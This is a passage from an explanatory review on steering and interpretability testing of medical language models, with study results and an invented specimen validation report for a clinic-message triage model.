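In a more practical test, three models wrote a diagnosis for each of 1,624 notes while the correct direction stayed active. The corrections and losses below are calculated from the reported net gains and numbers of changed answers.

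| Model | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net gain per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87 | 49 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69 | 49 | 1.2 |

Steering these models caused roughly two new errors for every three it corrected. It also required knowing the correct chapter in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a hospital usually knows which department is using the model.

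A hospital that knows the department can also name it in the prompt. In the multiple-choice task, telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but prompting is so much simpler that any steering method should have to outperform it.

Some failures are too severe for steering to be a sensible remedy. II-Medical-8B, a Qwen model with extra medical training, gave the same answer for about 98% of notes. Its activations clearly distinguished the chapters, but that information did not reach the output. Steering raised the probability of the correct answer only from 0.062 to 0.135, so a hospital would do better to choose another model.

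Vaidyanathan and colleagues also suggest using the directions to choose between answers. They predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer with more activity in the relevant direction. An orthopaedic surgeon in training and a medical student compared answers to 38 cases, and the prediction was right 55.7% of the time, which could easily be chance. It was right 76% of the time for the quarter of comparisons with the largest differences in activity. That is promising, but this split isn't in the planned analysis the paper describes, so another study should confirm the result.

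### Repairs that may not carry over

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) report in *Understanding clinical reasoning variability in medical large language models* that a repair that helps one medical model could harm another. They trained SAEs on clinical notes to compare MedGemma-27B with OpenBioLLM-70B. In MedGemma, the most active features represented particular words, while weaker ones represented meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the information evenly. According to the study, these differences changed how the models responded to retrieved information.

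Modi and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals validate safety separately for each architecture. This is sensible but may not go far enough. The two models also differ in size and training data, and both are transformers that generate text one token at a time, so the comparison doesn't show that architecture caused the difference. A hospital should validate each model separately and repeat the test when the vendor updates it.

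The test should include changes in wording. Modi and colleagues tested MedGemma, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 and found that changing only the prompt's format could shift accuracy at determining a cancer's stage by more than 50%. A report should give accuracy alongside stability, because stable answers are not enough on their own. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that some medical models that read both images and text answered reworded questions consistently because they relied on the text and made little use of the image.

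### A specimen report

The report below is for an invented model, UrgentNote 2.3, which labels messages to a clinic as urgent or routine and sends each to a department. The hospital wants to know whether it can use the model at a second site.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | UrgentNote 2.3, a 12-layer transformer. The hospital has stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. |
| Failure tested | The model labels an urgent message as routine. Before testing, the hospital required a sensitivity of at least 0.90 at each site, with false alarms on at most 10% of routine messages. |
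| Access | The tester had the weights, activations and gradients, but only a summary of the training data. |
| Starting performance | At site A, sensitivity was 0.93 on 600 urgent messages, with false alarms on 6% of 3,000 routine ones. |
| Parts ranked | The tester ranked all 36,864 MLP neurons by integrated gradients of the urgent logit, on 500 separate messages. |
| Intervention | She set the top 92 neurons to their average values and confirmed that this changed the logits. Sensitivity at site A fell from 0.93 to 0.61. |
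| Controls | She disturbed 20 random sets of 92 neurons by the same amount in the same layers. Sensitivity stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. |
| Repeats | Resampling the messages gave a 95% interval of 28 to 36 points for the fall. In five copies with a retrained final stage, the fall was 18 to 35 points. |
| Link to real inputs | The top neurons responded to headings on a form that nurses fill in at site A. Removing the headings lowered sensitivity to 0.84, and removing the same number of other words lowered it to 0.92. |
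| New data | At site B, patients type their own messages. Sensitivity was 0.81 on 200 urgent messages (95% interval 0.75 to 0.86), with false alarms on 7% of 2,000 routine ones. |
| New task | Silencing the same neurons lowered accuracy at choosing the department from 0.88 to 0.87. |
| Other models | The tester ranked the neurons of a competitor's model afresh. Silencing the top 92 lowered sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.88, and silencing random ones lowered it to 0.90. |
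| Repair tried | The vendor retrained the model without the headings, as version 2.4. At site B, this corrected 24 of the 38 missed messages, caused 5 new misses and raised false alarms from 7% to 9%. |
| Decision | The hospital will not use version 2.3 at site B. It will test version 2.4 on new messages. |
| Claim the results permit | Version 2.3 met the requirement at site A and failed it at site B. At site A, its detection of urgent messages depends heavily on 92 neurons and partly on the headings of the nurses' form. |

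The result at site B was enough to reject version 2.3 there. The internal test was useful because it led the tester to the headings, which could then be removed from real messages. Silencing the neurons did much more damage than removing the headings, so the neurons must also carry other information the model needs, and silencing them would have been a bad repair.

The hospital can't yet claim that version 2.4 is good enough. Version 2.4 detected 181 of the 200 urgent messages at site B, a sensitivity of 0.905, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.86 and 0.94. The vendor also designed the repair after learning about the failure on those messages, so a fair test needs new messages.

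All five retrained copies depended on the same neurons, but only their final stage was new, and the competitor's model did not show a similar dependence in this test. The tester should therefore not describe the weakness as shared by transformers, or even by triage models.
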